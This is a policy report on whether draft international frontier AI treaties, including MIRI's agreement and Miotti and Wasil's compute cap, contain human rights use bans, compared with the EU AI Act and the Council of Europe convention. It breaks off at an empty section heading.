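# Human rights content in proposed frontier AI safety treaties

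## The draft treaties and the two kinds of prohibition

A frontier AI treaty draft is a published proposal for an agreement between states that would limit, license or halt the development of the most capable AI models. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and their successors. Some drafts are complete legal texts with numbered articles and definitions. Others describe the obligations in ordinary prose, but in enough detail to be checked clause by clause. Most drafters fear a catastrophe in which an AI system escapes human control or helps somebody build a biological weapon. Human rights lawyers' complaints about AI concern things that governments and companies already do to people with ordinary systems, such as tracking them in the street or scoring their behaviour. Drafters differ on whether a treaty against catastrophe should also forbid practices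 like these.

The first drafts appeared in 2023. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) trace the policy activity that produced them to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The same year, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments held summits and founded safety institutes, but many researchers thought the response inadequate because so much of it relied on voluntary commitments or loosely worded principles. They wanted an international agreement, rather than national laws alone, partly because AI chips come from a global supply chain, so compliance is hard to check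 without foreign cooperation. Harm from AI also crosses borders, and a state that fears its rivals will race ahead has a reason to neglect safety.

Researchers and campaigners write these texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has produced the longest. Others come from PauseAI, a protest movement; the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit; and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Few of the writers have negotiated a treaty. One of the full-length drafts, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its writers say they are "not policymakers" and do not know international law well. They offer their articles as an illustration of useful provisions,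 and it makes sense to read most of the other drafts the same way.

### Training, inference and compute thresholds

Developers make an AI model by training it. Computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, as when a student asks a chatbot a question or a police force searches camera footage for a face. The distinction matters for treaties because a rule about training may not cover inference.

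Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. According to MIRI's full-length draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the same 16 chips would need about two years for 10²⁴ FLOP, and 1,600 of them would need a week. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

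A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a draft forbids, licenses or monitors training. Drafters favour compute thresholds because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable and therefore to carry more risk. The chips used for training are also physical goods from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors can find and count them. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, attaching extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Biden administration executive order required reports from developers of models above 10²⁶.

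Treaty drafters generally set lower thresholds, as Scholefield and colleagues found when they compared the proposals. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and the researcher Akash Wasil chose 10²¹ FLOP. Tolga Bilge chose 10²³ for his Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Robert Trager and others suggested 10²⁴ in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), and PauseAI suggested 10²⁵ in its *PauseAI Proposal* (2024). The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest, but the significance of a threshold depends on what happens above it. Bilge would reserve development above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it entirely above 2.5 × 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals, separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring.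 Only four of the eight proposals specify any number. One of them, a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and others for a "Global Compute Pause Button", sets a strict threshold of 10²⁵.

A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap therefore does not pause AI development, even when it is below what companies commonly use. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the number, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. Even the drafts with the most exact numbers use them as a proxy for how powerful a system may become. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they chose computation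 because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

### The main drafts

Two further proposals do not set a single compute limit. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others at CIGI, sorts AI systems by levels of risk described in words. A framework convention sets out general duties, and states can later add protocols, which are separate agreements with specific duties for the states that join them. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a policy plan that includes an outline of an international agreement against artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks.

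| Draft | Author | Date | Form | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Governance of Civilian AI* | Trager and others | August 2023 | Outline | States meet common standards of oversight, and an international body certifies them |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Miotti and Wasil | November 2023 | Full articles | No AI development above a global compute cap |
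| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Bilge | Undated, before March 2025 | Outline | A joint laboratory alone may develop models above 10²³ FLOP; nobody may above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| *PauseAI Proposal* | PauseAI | 2024 | Outline | No training of models beyond GPT-4's level without assurance of safety |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Cass-Beggs and others (CIGI) | 2024 | Outline | A joint laboratory for systems above "tolerable" risk; a ban above "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist |
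| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport | 2024 | Outline | No superintelligence for 20 years |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues | March 2025 | Outline | Audits above a compute threshold; safety institutes may pause development |
| Global Compute Pause Button | Al Ramiah and others | 2025 | Outline | Caps on training computation, backed by licences and chip registries |
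| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Undated; the book appeared in 2025 | Full articles | No development of superintelligence, with limits on training and research |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | Full articles | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no research that leads towards superintelligence |

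Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the earliest full text in the table. The 2026 publications mostly elaborate MIRI's draft. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide issued in May, covers fifteen articles and explains that the drafters modelled the first on Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement itself appeared again in July in the proceedings of an AI safety conference. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, takes its regime from the same draft. Finke adds exit terms, which drafters had neglected. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for resuming development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

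### Capability limits and use bans

The central rule in almost all of these drafts is a capability limit, which forbids or restricts building a system because of how powerful it is or may become, regardless of its intended use. The clearest case is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. The prohibition starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the agreement, since otherwise a developer could keep improving an old model. A consortium of hospitals that used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model to look for cancer drugs would break the rule just as a weapons laboratory would.

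The draft treaty on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this logic in its definitions. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that safely, so the article adds that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector who finds a training run over the limit therefore does not have to establish its purpose.

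A use ban, by contrast, forbids a purpose or practice, whatever model is used for it. The standard example is social scoring. Under the EU's AI Act, it is illegal for a city government to rate residents over several years on their behaviour or personal traits and then refuse housing to those whose low scores come from something unrelated to housing, such as the company they keep. The amount of computation doesn't matter. The scoring could run on a simple statistical model trained on a laptop, with billions of times less computation than any threshold in the table. To establish a breach, an investigator has to find out how the authority used the scores and whom this affected.

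The two rules also tend to apply at different stages. Compute limits apply during training. *The Closing Window* describes a regime in which inference on existing AI systems stays legal, on the ground that these systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Social scoring and mass surveillance happen mainly at inference, when a finished system is used on people. The division is not perfect, because the regime would also require monitoring even small clusters of chips that could run a catastrophically dangerous model, but that requirement is still based on the model's power. A state could therefore comply with a ban on large training runs while scoring all its citizens, or outlaw scoring while training models without limits.

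The usual list of use bans comes largely from two texts. UNESCO's nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is longer and legally binding. In its original form it bans social scoring, harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's age or disability, and predictions based only on profiling that someone will commit a crime. It also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images, reading emotions at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons), and sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as their race or politics. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as the search for a missing person. The explanatory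 report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with its human rights treaty on AI lists both texts among the instruments the negotiators took into account.

### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, that exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part in the negotiations. The Council of Europe describes the convention on its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. It is the one binding AI treaty built on human rights, so it is the natural comparison for any rights clauses in a frontier AI treaty.

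The Council of Europe (2024) treaty places its duties on states. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with its human rights obligations, and must protect elections, courts and public debate from AI that would undermine them. Other articles cover dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability for harm. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to an authority. States must also assess and reduce risks to human rights, set up independent oversight, and report on their work within two years of joining.

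These duties are broad, but they leave states some discretion. The phrase "adopt or maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty is meant to make existing human rights obligations effective where AI is involved, and none of its provisions is meant to create new human rights.

The Convention does not ban any use of AI outright. Its closest provision to a ban is Article 16, paragraph 4, under which each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, each state decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and whether to ban it or take a milder measure. The report advises states to consider bans only for unacceptable risks and to review any ban so that they can reverse it later. A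 government could therefore examine its own social scoring, decide that it is compatible with human rights, and continue it without breaching this paragraph, although it would still have to comply with the Convention's other articles and the rest of human rights law.

The Convention also has large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human rights law. The Convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, but it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development until a system becomes available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. This last exemption matters most for the comparison with frontier drafts, because it means the Convention normally does not cover a very large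 training run inside a laboratory, which MIRI's draft would prohibit. The Convention's duties apply to the system and its design once the developer makes the system available.

Private companies build most frontier models, but the Convention requires states to apply it in full only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. States must also address the risks from all other private activity, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had argued that the treaty should cover private actors. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group that follows AI law, reports that PACE's review of the draft also sought tighter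 limits on the national security exemption and room for bans on uses incompatible with human rights. Three parties have so far filed declarations on the private sector. Norway will apply the Convention's obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

Whether the Convention binds anyone also depends on ratification, which has been slow. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine; the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force. The Convention needs five ratifications to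 enter into force, at least three of them by member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

Governments have made less progress on frontier AI itself. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international proposals on computing power as being at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". By December, no group of states had signed a treaty that caps, licenses or halts the training of frontier models. When Scher and colleagues republished their agreement in July, they kept the sentence acknowledging that the political will for it does not yet exist.

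## What counts as human rights content, and how omission differs from exclusion

No court or inspector has ever applied a frontier AI treaty, so the wording of the drafts is the main evidence of what they would do for human rights. Where a clause appears in the text and whether it binds states matter more than whether it contains the word "rights". For example, a draft can endorse privacy in its preamble and still leave governments free to watch everyone, while another can ban social scoring without mentioning rights.

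### Five kinds of rights content

The clauses in this table are invented. All five concern surveillance or privacy, but only the use ban would stop a government from watching its population with AI.

| Kind | Invented clause | Effect on a state that joins |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | "Each Party shall prohibit the use of AI to track the general population in public places." | It must outlaw the practice, whatever model is involved |
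| Rights safeguard | "Inspectors shall not copy private messages from a computer they examine." | It gains or accepts limits on the treaty's own inspections; no use of AI becomes illegal |
| Rights language in a preamble or list of principles | "Recalling that everyone has a right to privacy..." | Usually no duty, though the words can guide the reading of other clauses |
| Rights harm named as a motive | "Alarmed that advanced AI could let a government watch every citizen..." | No duty |
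| Place reserved for a protocol | "The Parties may adopt a protocol on surveillance." | No duty until a protocol exists and the state joins it |

A ban on a use of AI must be worded as an obligation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) compares rules in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It found direct wording such as "shall not" in 28 of the EU's 29 prohibitions and 12 of Brazil's 14. Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates mostly rely on "should", which does not create an obligation. Japan and Taiwan tend to prescribe precautions, so anyone who takes them has complied even if the harm still occurs. A treaty clause telling states to "take measures to reduce the risk of unlawful surveillance" would have the same weakness, as does the duty in the Council of Europe's convention merely to consider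 a ban.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers how states make and interpret treaties, a preamble is part of the context for interpreting a treaty's articles. If an article left it unclear whether inspectors could read a researcher's private messages, a preamble about privacy might influence the answer. But a state cannot breach a preamble. Principles differ because drafters often put them among the articles. There, a clause such as "the Parties shall be guided by respect for privacy" is binding, but so loose that a breach would be hard to prove.

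A binding article can also mention rights without adding a firm duty to protect them. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* requires states to regulate developers working between its two compute thresholds, and gives rules "protecting safety and fundamental rights" as one example of suitable regulation. A state could instead choose the other examples, such as information security and outside audits.

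A later protocol can add a ban that a treaty left room for, though this may take decades. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which entered into force in 1983, allows states to add protocols on further weapons, and in 1995 they added one that prohibits the use of lasers designed to blind people. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), the main global treaty on freedoms such as privacy and speech, let states keep the death penalty for the most serious crimes. A separate protocol of 1989 provides for abolishing the death penalty, but many states that joined the Covenant have not joined the protocol. Both texts appear in *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its Optional Protocols* (2009), a booklet from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR).

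### Which right each use ban protects

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) name the rights that the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act protect, including privacy, data protection, equality, free expression, assembly and the presumption of innocence. The Commission gives one list for all eight bans and takes it from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which does not bind countries outside the EU. The Covenant is a better measure for a global treaty, and two of its articles cover most of the relevant rights.

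Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 19 protects both holding opinions and expressing them. States may restrict expression by law where necessary for purposes such as national security or the reputation of others. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an interpretation by the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explains that the right to hold an opinion, by contrast, permits no exception or restriction and includes the freedom to change one's mind.

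| Usual use ban | Main Covenant rights | Difficulty in the match |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance; live facial recognition in public | Privacy (Article 17); expression (19); assembly (21) | Article 17 allows surveillance that is lawful and not arbitrary |
| Scraping faces to build a database | Privacy (17) | Many of the images are already public |
| Reading emotions at work or school | Privacy (17) | The Covenant does not mention emotions |
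| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics or religion | Privacy (17); opinion (19); religion (18); equality (26) | Inferring an opinion differs from punishing it |
| Social scoring | Privacy (17); equality (26) | A score based on unpaid bills may not discriminate on a ground that Article 26 covers |
| Harmful manipulation | Opinion (19); voting and public affairs (25) | Ordinary persuasion is lawful |
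| Exploiting people's age or disability | Protection of children (24); equality (26) | Article 24 does not cover adults |
| Predicting crime from profiling alone | Presumption of innocence (14); liberty (9); privacy (17) | Article 14 protects people already charged with an offence |

The wording of the rights affects how a drafter would have to write the bans. Since Article 17 forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference, a surveillance ban has to separate justified searches from unjustified ones, as the AI Act does with its police exceptions for live facial recognition. A ban on coercing opinions would need no security exception. But the AI Act's manipulation ban is narrower than the right, because it applies only when a technique distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system that quietly shifted a million readers' views on immigration might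 interfere with their opinions and still fall outside the ban if nobody could show such harm.

The Covenant binds its parties whether they use AI or paper files, so leaving a ban on social scoring out of a frontier AI treaty would not make scoring lawful. Such a ban would mainly spare people from having to prove that each scheme breaches a general right.

### Inclusion, omission and exclusion

A draft counts as an inclusion if it bans certain uses of AI or creates a binding duty to adopt such a ban. A draft that does neither is an exclusion if its drafters say they left such matters out, and an omission if they don't. An inclusion can still be narrow. The AI Act has eight bans, but the Commission's guidelines list areas they don't cover, including national security, defence and most research.

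Whether a treaty contains a ban depends on its operative articles, meaning those that create duties. A reader has to check all of them, along with the definitions and any annexes, before recording that there is no ban. Schwab and colleagues followed a similar rule for national laws, recording a "confirmed absence" only after completing a fixed search of official sources and putting the result to an outside expert. Otherwise they marked the coverage as uncertain. Annexes make this check harder for treaty drafts because some do not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves much of its detail to annexes for negotiators to finish, so a finding about it can only concern the published text.

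The best evidence of an exclusion is a scope clause or a plain statement in the authors' commentary. Scholefield and colleagues provide a good example because they state both the decision and the reason. They exclude "systemic risks", giving the labour market, the environment and global inequality as examples, because the proposals they discuss do not directly apply to these risks. An exclusion covers only what it states, so a sentence about employment would not show that anyone had made a decision about social scoring.

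A savings clause, which preserves a state's freedom to make other laws, is weaker evidence. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* includes one covering national rules based on "the domains in which the artificial intelligence can be applied". Those words are broad enough to include policing, and the article's heading refers to regulation beyond the treaty's scope. But the clause mentions neither rights nor use bans, and drafters often preserve other laws in general terms without any particular law in mind.

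Authors' later statements can also help, such as MIRI's 2026 guide to its agreement, which begins with the agreement's context and purpose. They deserve less weight than a commentary published with the draft, because an author may have thought of the reason only after a critic asked. International law treats background material with similar caution. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty's preparatory work to be used to confirm its meaning, but to determine that meaning only if the ordinary reading is ambiguous, obscure, manifestly absurd or unreasonable (Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). If none of a treaty's articles outlawed mass surveillance, an author's claim in an interview that the treaty did so would not make it an inclusion.

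When a treaty leaves something unmentioned, one can sometimes infer that it was meant to be excluded, but only if the rest of the text and the treaty's object and purpose support the inference. The International Court of Justice (2016) took this position in a dispute between Nicaragua and Colombia. Colombia had given notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, an American treaty on settling disputes, and Nicaragua sued during the one-year notice period. The Pact provided that a withdrawal would not affect cases begun before the notice, and Colombia inferred that its withdrawal did affect cases begun afterwards. The Court rejected this, partly because most of the Pact's articles would then have lost their effect while the Pact was still in force.

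When a draft treaty bans large training runs but never mentions social scoring, the text rarely shows why. The omission may reflect a decision to keep the treaty narrow, an assumption that human rights law already dealt with scoring, or a failure to consider it.

Schwab and colleagues give an example of a misleading gap. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign for international prohibitions on AI, reported agreement across its workshops on six areas, such as loss of control and mass manipulation. On a strict reading, these areas do not cover eight of the EU's prohibitions on surveillance practices, including the ban on scraping facial images. But the campaign names mass surveillance among its own examples of red lines, so a reader who saw only the six areas might wrongly conclude that it had decided against surveillance bans.

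### Hard cases

Some drafters would require models to be tested for dangerous abilities before release, often including "persuasion and manipulation". A treaty that forbade any model scoring too high would protect many of the same people as a ban on manipulative use, but the two rules cover different conduct. Under the capability limit, a casino could still use a weaker, permitted model to manipulate gambling addicts. The use ban would prohibit that, but it would allow a laboratory to build an extraordinarily persuasive model and lock it away. Schwab and colleagues counted the two types separately, finding 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes. A draft with only the persuasion limit therefore has no use ban, but calling this an omission without mentioning the limit would understate the protection the draft offers.

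A compute cap could slow surveillance technology by accident, for instance by preventing a model good enough to follow every phone call in a country. Some people would be safer from surveillance as a result, but the cap would not make any surveillance illegal. The useful test is whether a government could continue the practice with a permitted model. It usually could, because face recognition and scoring need little computation.

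This report does not count a compute cap as human rights content merely because the cap is meant to keep people alive. If it did, every draft against human extinction would qualify, and readers could no longer tell from the label whether a draft bans surveillance or scoring. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' duties to regulate AI, approaches existential threats through the right to life, and it is reasonable to argue on that basis that a capability limit can itself serve a human right. The study also points out that AI can advance rights, for example by helping to contain disease outbreaks, so a limit that delayed such tools would also hinder rights.

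Benefit-sharing clauses commit states to spreading the gains from safe AI around the world. They serve everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, recognised in Article 15 of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. Such a clause may bind states, at least to cooperate in good faith, but it forbids no practice and does not protect anyone from the treaty's inspectors. A government could share medical AI generously with poorer countries while using AI to score its own citizens, and the clause would give those citizens no grounds for complaint.

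A draft treaty may also come with a paper that describes a human rights harm as a danger, even though the treaty's articles do nothing about it. MIRI's drafters warn that AI used for mass surveillance and "police-state oppression" could concentrate power to an extreme degree, then add that humanity can probably survive such risks. This passage shows that the drafters knew of the harm and ranked it below extinction. They may still want a treaty to deal with both, so the ranking alone doesn't exclude the harm. Unless they also state that surveillance lies outside their treaty, leaving it out is an omission.

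## Drafts that limit computing power or halt superintelligence and contain no use bans

Two of the drafts built around a capability limit, Miotti and Wasil's treaty and MIRI's agreement, are complete legal texts, and neither contains a use ban. Under MIRI's agreement, a government that kept its training runs small could train one model to track faces across its cities and use another to score its citizens' private messages without breaching the agreement. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, it could not use a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 to score the messages, but it could use a smaller one.

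### Miotti and Wasil's compute cap

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* requires states to prohibit AI systems developed with more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation, the "Moratorium Threshold". States must regulate systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and that limit, and anyone who develops or uses such a system must show that they follow the rules. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹ FLOP for this treaty, which is the threshold for regulation rather than prohibition.

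Article II requires states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, by civilians or the military. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold, so nobody could lawfully run it or keep a copy. This report does not count the prohibition as a use ban because it applies whatever the system is used for. It would stop a school from marking homework with DeepSeek-V3, but not a secret police force from reading opposition leaders' letters with a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The police force would still have to follow any regulations its own government had written for systems of that size.

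Another paragraph of Article II bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems without reference to computation. The treaty's definition of dangerous systems includes any that pose "severe global or national security risks", and a lawyer for people under surveillance could try to argue that a tracking system falls under this definition. The argument would probably fail because the other systems on the list are all at least as capable as a human, the preamble is about catastrophe for all humankind, and a government that tracks dissidents will usually describe the tracking as a defence of national security. If another state took up the complaint, Article XII would oblige the two states only to consult to seek a peaceful settlement.

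The treaty mentions fundamental rights once, in Article II, which gives rules protecting them as one example of the safeguards a state might choose for the regulated band. The preamble reaffirms the UN's commitment to cooperate on problems of an "economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian character", a phrase from Article 1 of the UN Charter. Miotti and Wasil leave out the rest of the Charter's sentence, which promises respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms. The omission is weak evidence of their intentions, but including the rest would have put human rights into the preamble without changing the compute cap.

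The decision to end the ban also would not depend on human rights, including how governments had used AI on people while it was in force. States would negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the Moratorium Threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

Miotti and Wasil issued a revised version in September 2025, but its articles are the same as in 2023, including a misprint in Article XI ("FLIP threshold" for "FLOP threshold"). Between the two versions, the EU adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe opened its convention for signature, so the drafters could have borrowed rights clauses from either. They didn't, but they also left the thresholds unchanged, even though under the treaty these are expected to fall as algorithms improve, so the revision doesn't amount to a decision against use bans.

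*Taking control* (2023), a companion paper published a month before the treaty, sets out a plan for reaching it. The United States and the United Kingdom would adopt national compute caps at once, and the first country to put the whole regime in place would draft a treaty for a global moratorium. The paper's subtitle presents the plan as policy against extinction risks, which gives the treaty's purpose without explicitly excluding other harms.

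Miotti also leads ControlAI, which has campaigned against deepfakes (AI-made images, video or sound that imitate real people). A law against sexual deepfakes is a use ban, because the offence lies in what somebody does to the victim, and a small model is enough to commit it. At least one of the drafters therefore works on use bans. The treaty does not mention deepfakes or explain why it leaves them out. Its clause preserving national regulation would let any state ban them, but the clause is too general to show that the drafters deliberately excluded such harms, so their absence counts as an omission.

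### Bilge, PauseAI and *A Narrow Path*

Bilge's treaty, PauseAI's proposal and *A Narrow Path* are outlines whose main rule is a capability limit. Comparisons of treaty proposals usually sort them by that limit, which is not enough to confirm that the rest of each document contains no use ban. By the standard that Schwab and colleagues applied to national laws, all three count as "uncertain" on use bans. It is still possible to work out how much surveillance and scoring their main rules would allow.

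Bilge's treaty is the oldest of the three. Miotti and Wasil took some of their principles from it and cite it as a 2023 blueprint. The treaty reserves training runs between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a joint international laboratory. The laboratory's models would be the most powerful that anyone could lawfully build, and member states would presumably want to use them. A limit on who may train a model doesn't restrict what a government may do with it afterwards, so a treaty with a joint laboratory needs use bans more than one that simply stops training.

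PauseAI would let developers train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only if safety is assured. According to MIRI, about 30 models had been trained above that threshold as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. A limit that covers so few models would not affect practically any face-recognition or scoring system now in use. A finding that a model is safe to train would not restrict its customers either, because a model can be harmless in itself and still help a ministry sort housing applicants by their friends' politics.

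Campaigners against AI companies often add other demands, such as a ban on training with copyrighted work or liability for developers when criminals use their models. Adding these demands to a pause treaty would not give it a use ban. A copyright rule protects authors' interests in their work, and a liability rule lets victims sue developers, but a government could comply with both and still surveil its population.

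Of the three limits, the 20-year ban on superintelligence in *A Narrow Path* is the least related to present surveillance, since police can match faces against a watch list without a machine that exceeds humans at every task. Miotti and Bilge both worked on the plan, so it has the same connection to ControlAI's deepfake campaign as the compute-cap treaty. The lack of use bans is an exclusion if *A Narrow Path* states that such harms are outside the plan, and otherwise an omission. The 20-year ban alone doesn't settle which it is.

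### MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear treaty's preamble begins with the devastation of nuclear war and soon adds that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all. MIRI's begins with the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone, and ends by seeking to preserve the benefits of AI that stays well short of superintelligence. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with the same warning in the same words. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no human rights clause, and the preamble to MIRI's agreement mentions no human rights.

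The nuclear model divides a technology into a forbidden part and a beneficial part, and MIRI's drafters draw the line between them by distance from superintelligence. Surveillance with today's models is therefore permitted. The abstract in the July 2026 conference proceedings describes the agreement as preserving access to "current, safe AI applications", which is accurate if "safe" means unable to wipe out humanity. The drafters use the word in the same sense in their notes on the definition of AI, where they worry that the definition is too broad and would not want it to cover "obviously-safe" systems such as spellcheck or image recognition. But a network of street cameras that identifies passers-by is an image recognition system, and the AI Act restricts police use of such networks.

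Scher and colleagues did consider how a use ban is written. They quote the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for Article I, and point out that its wording isn't meant to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. Because superintelligence might be fatal as soon as it existed, they wanted a rule that applied earlier, so Article I forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. This is a good argument that a use ban would be too weak against superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to social scoring, which harms nobody until an authority applies the score.

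Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models, and requires supervision of permitted runs from 10²² FLOP. The state must report a supervised run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and hand over the code and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff can examine the training data under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing at the site and check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP require no report or approval.

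Article V requires any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to sit in a facility that the state has declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is 16 partly because hobbyists almost never own that many and partly because smaller groups would be hard to find. States have 120 days to gather the larger groups into declared facilities, and must then update their register at least every 90 days. Groups of 16 or fewer can stay outside the system if nobody links them or moves them to escape monitoring.

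Article VII requires states to accept continuous checks on what the chips at declared facilities are doing. The Technical Body could post inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to check whether the operator described it truthfully. It could also slow the connections between chips. Training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow enough connections can run finished models but cannot efficiently train large new ones. The stated aim of these measures is to prevent prohibited activities such as large-scale training. A data centre that only runs inference would meet that aim and could still run a scoring programme.

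The fifth paragraph of Article VII allows lighter checks at some sites, depending on how likely the chips are to run AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. A sensitive facility might have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to less of the building. The drafters explain in their notes that intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and accept that states could see unequal treatment as unfair. A domestic security service is also the kind of agency that would run a mass surveillance programme. Inspectors have no mandate to look for such a programme at any site, so the lighter checks don't make one legal, but they do make outsiders less likely to come across it.

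### A surveillance state under MIRI's agreement

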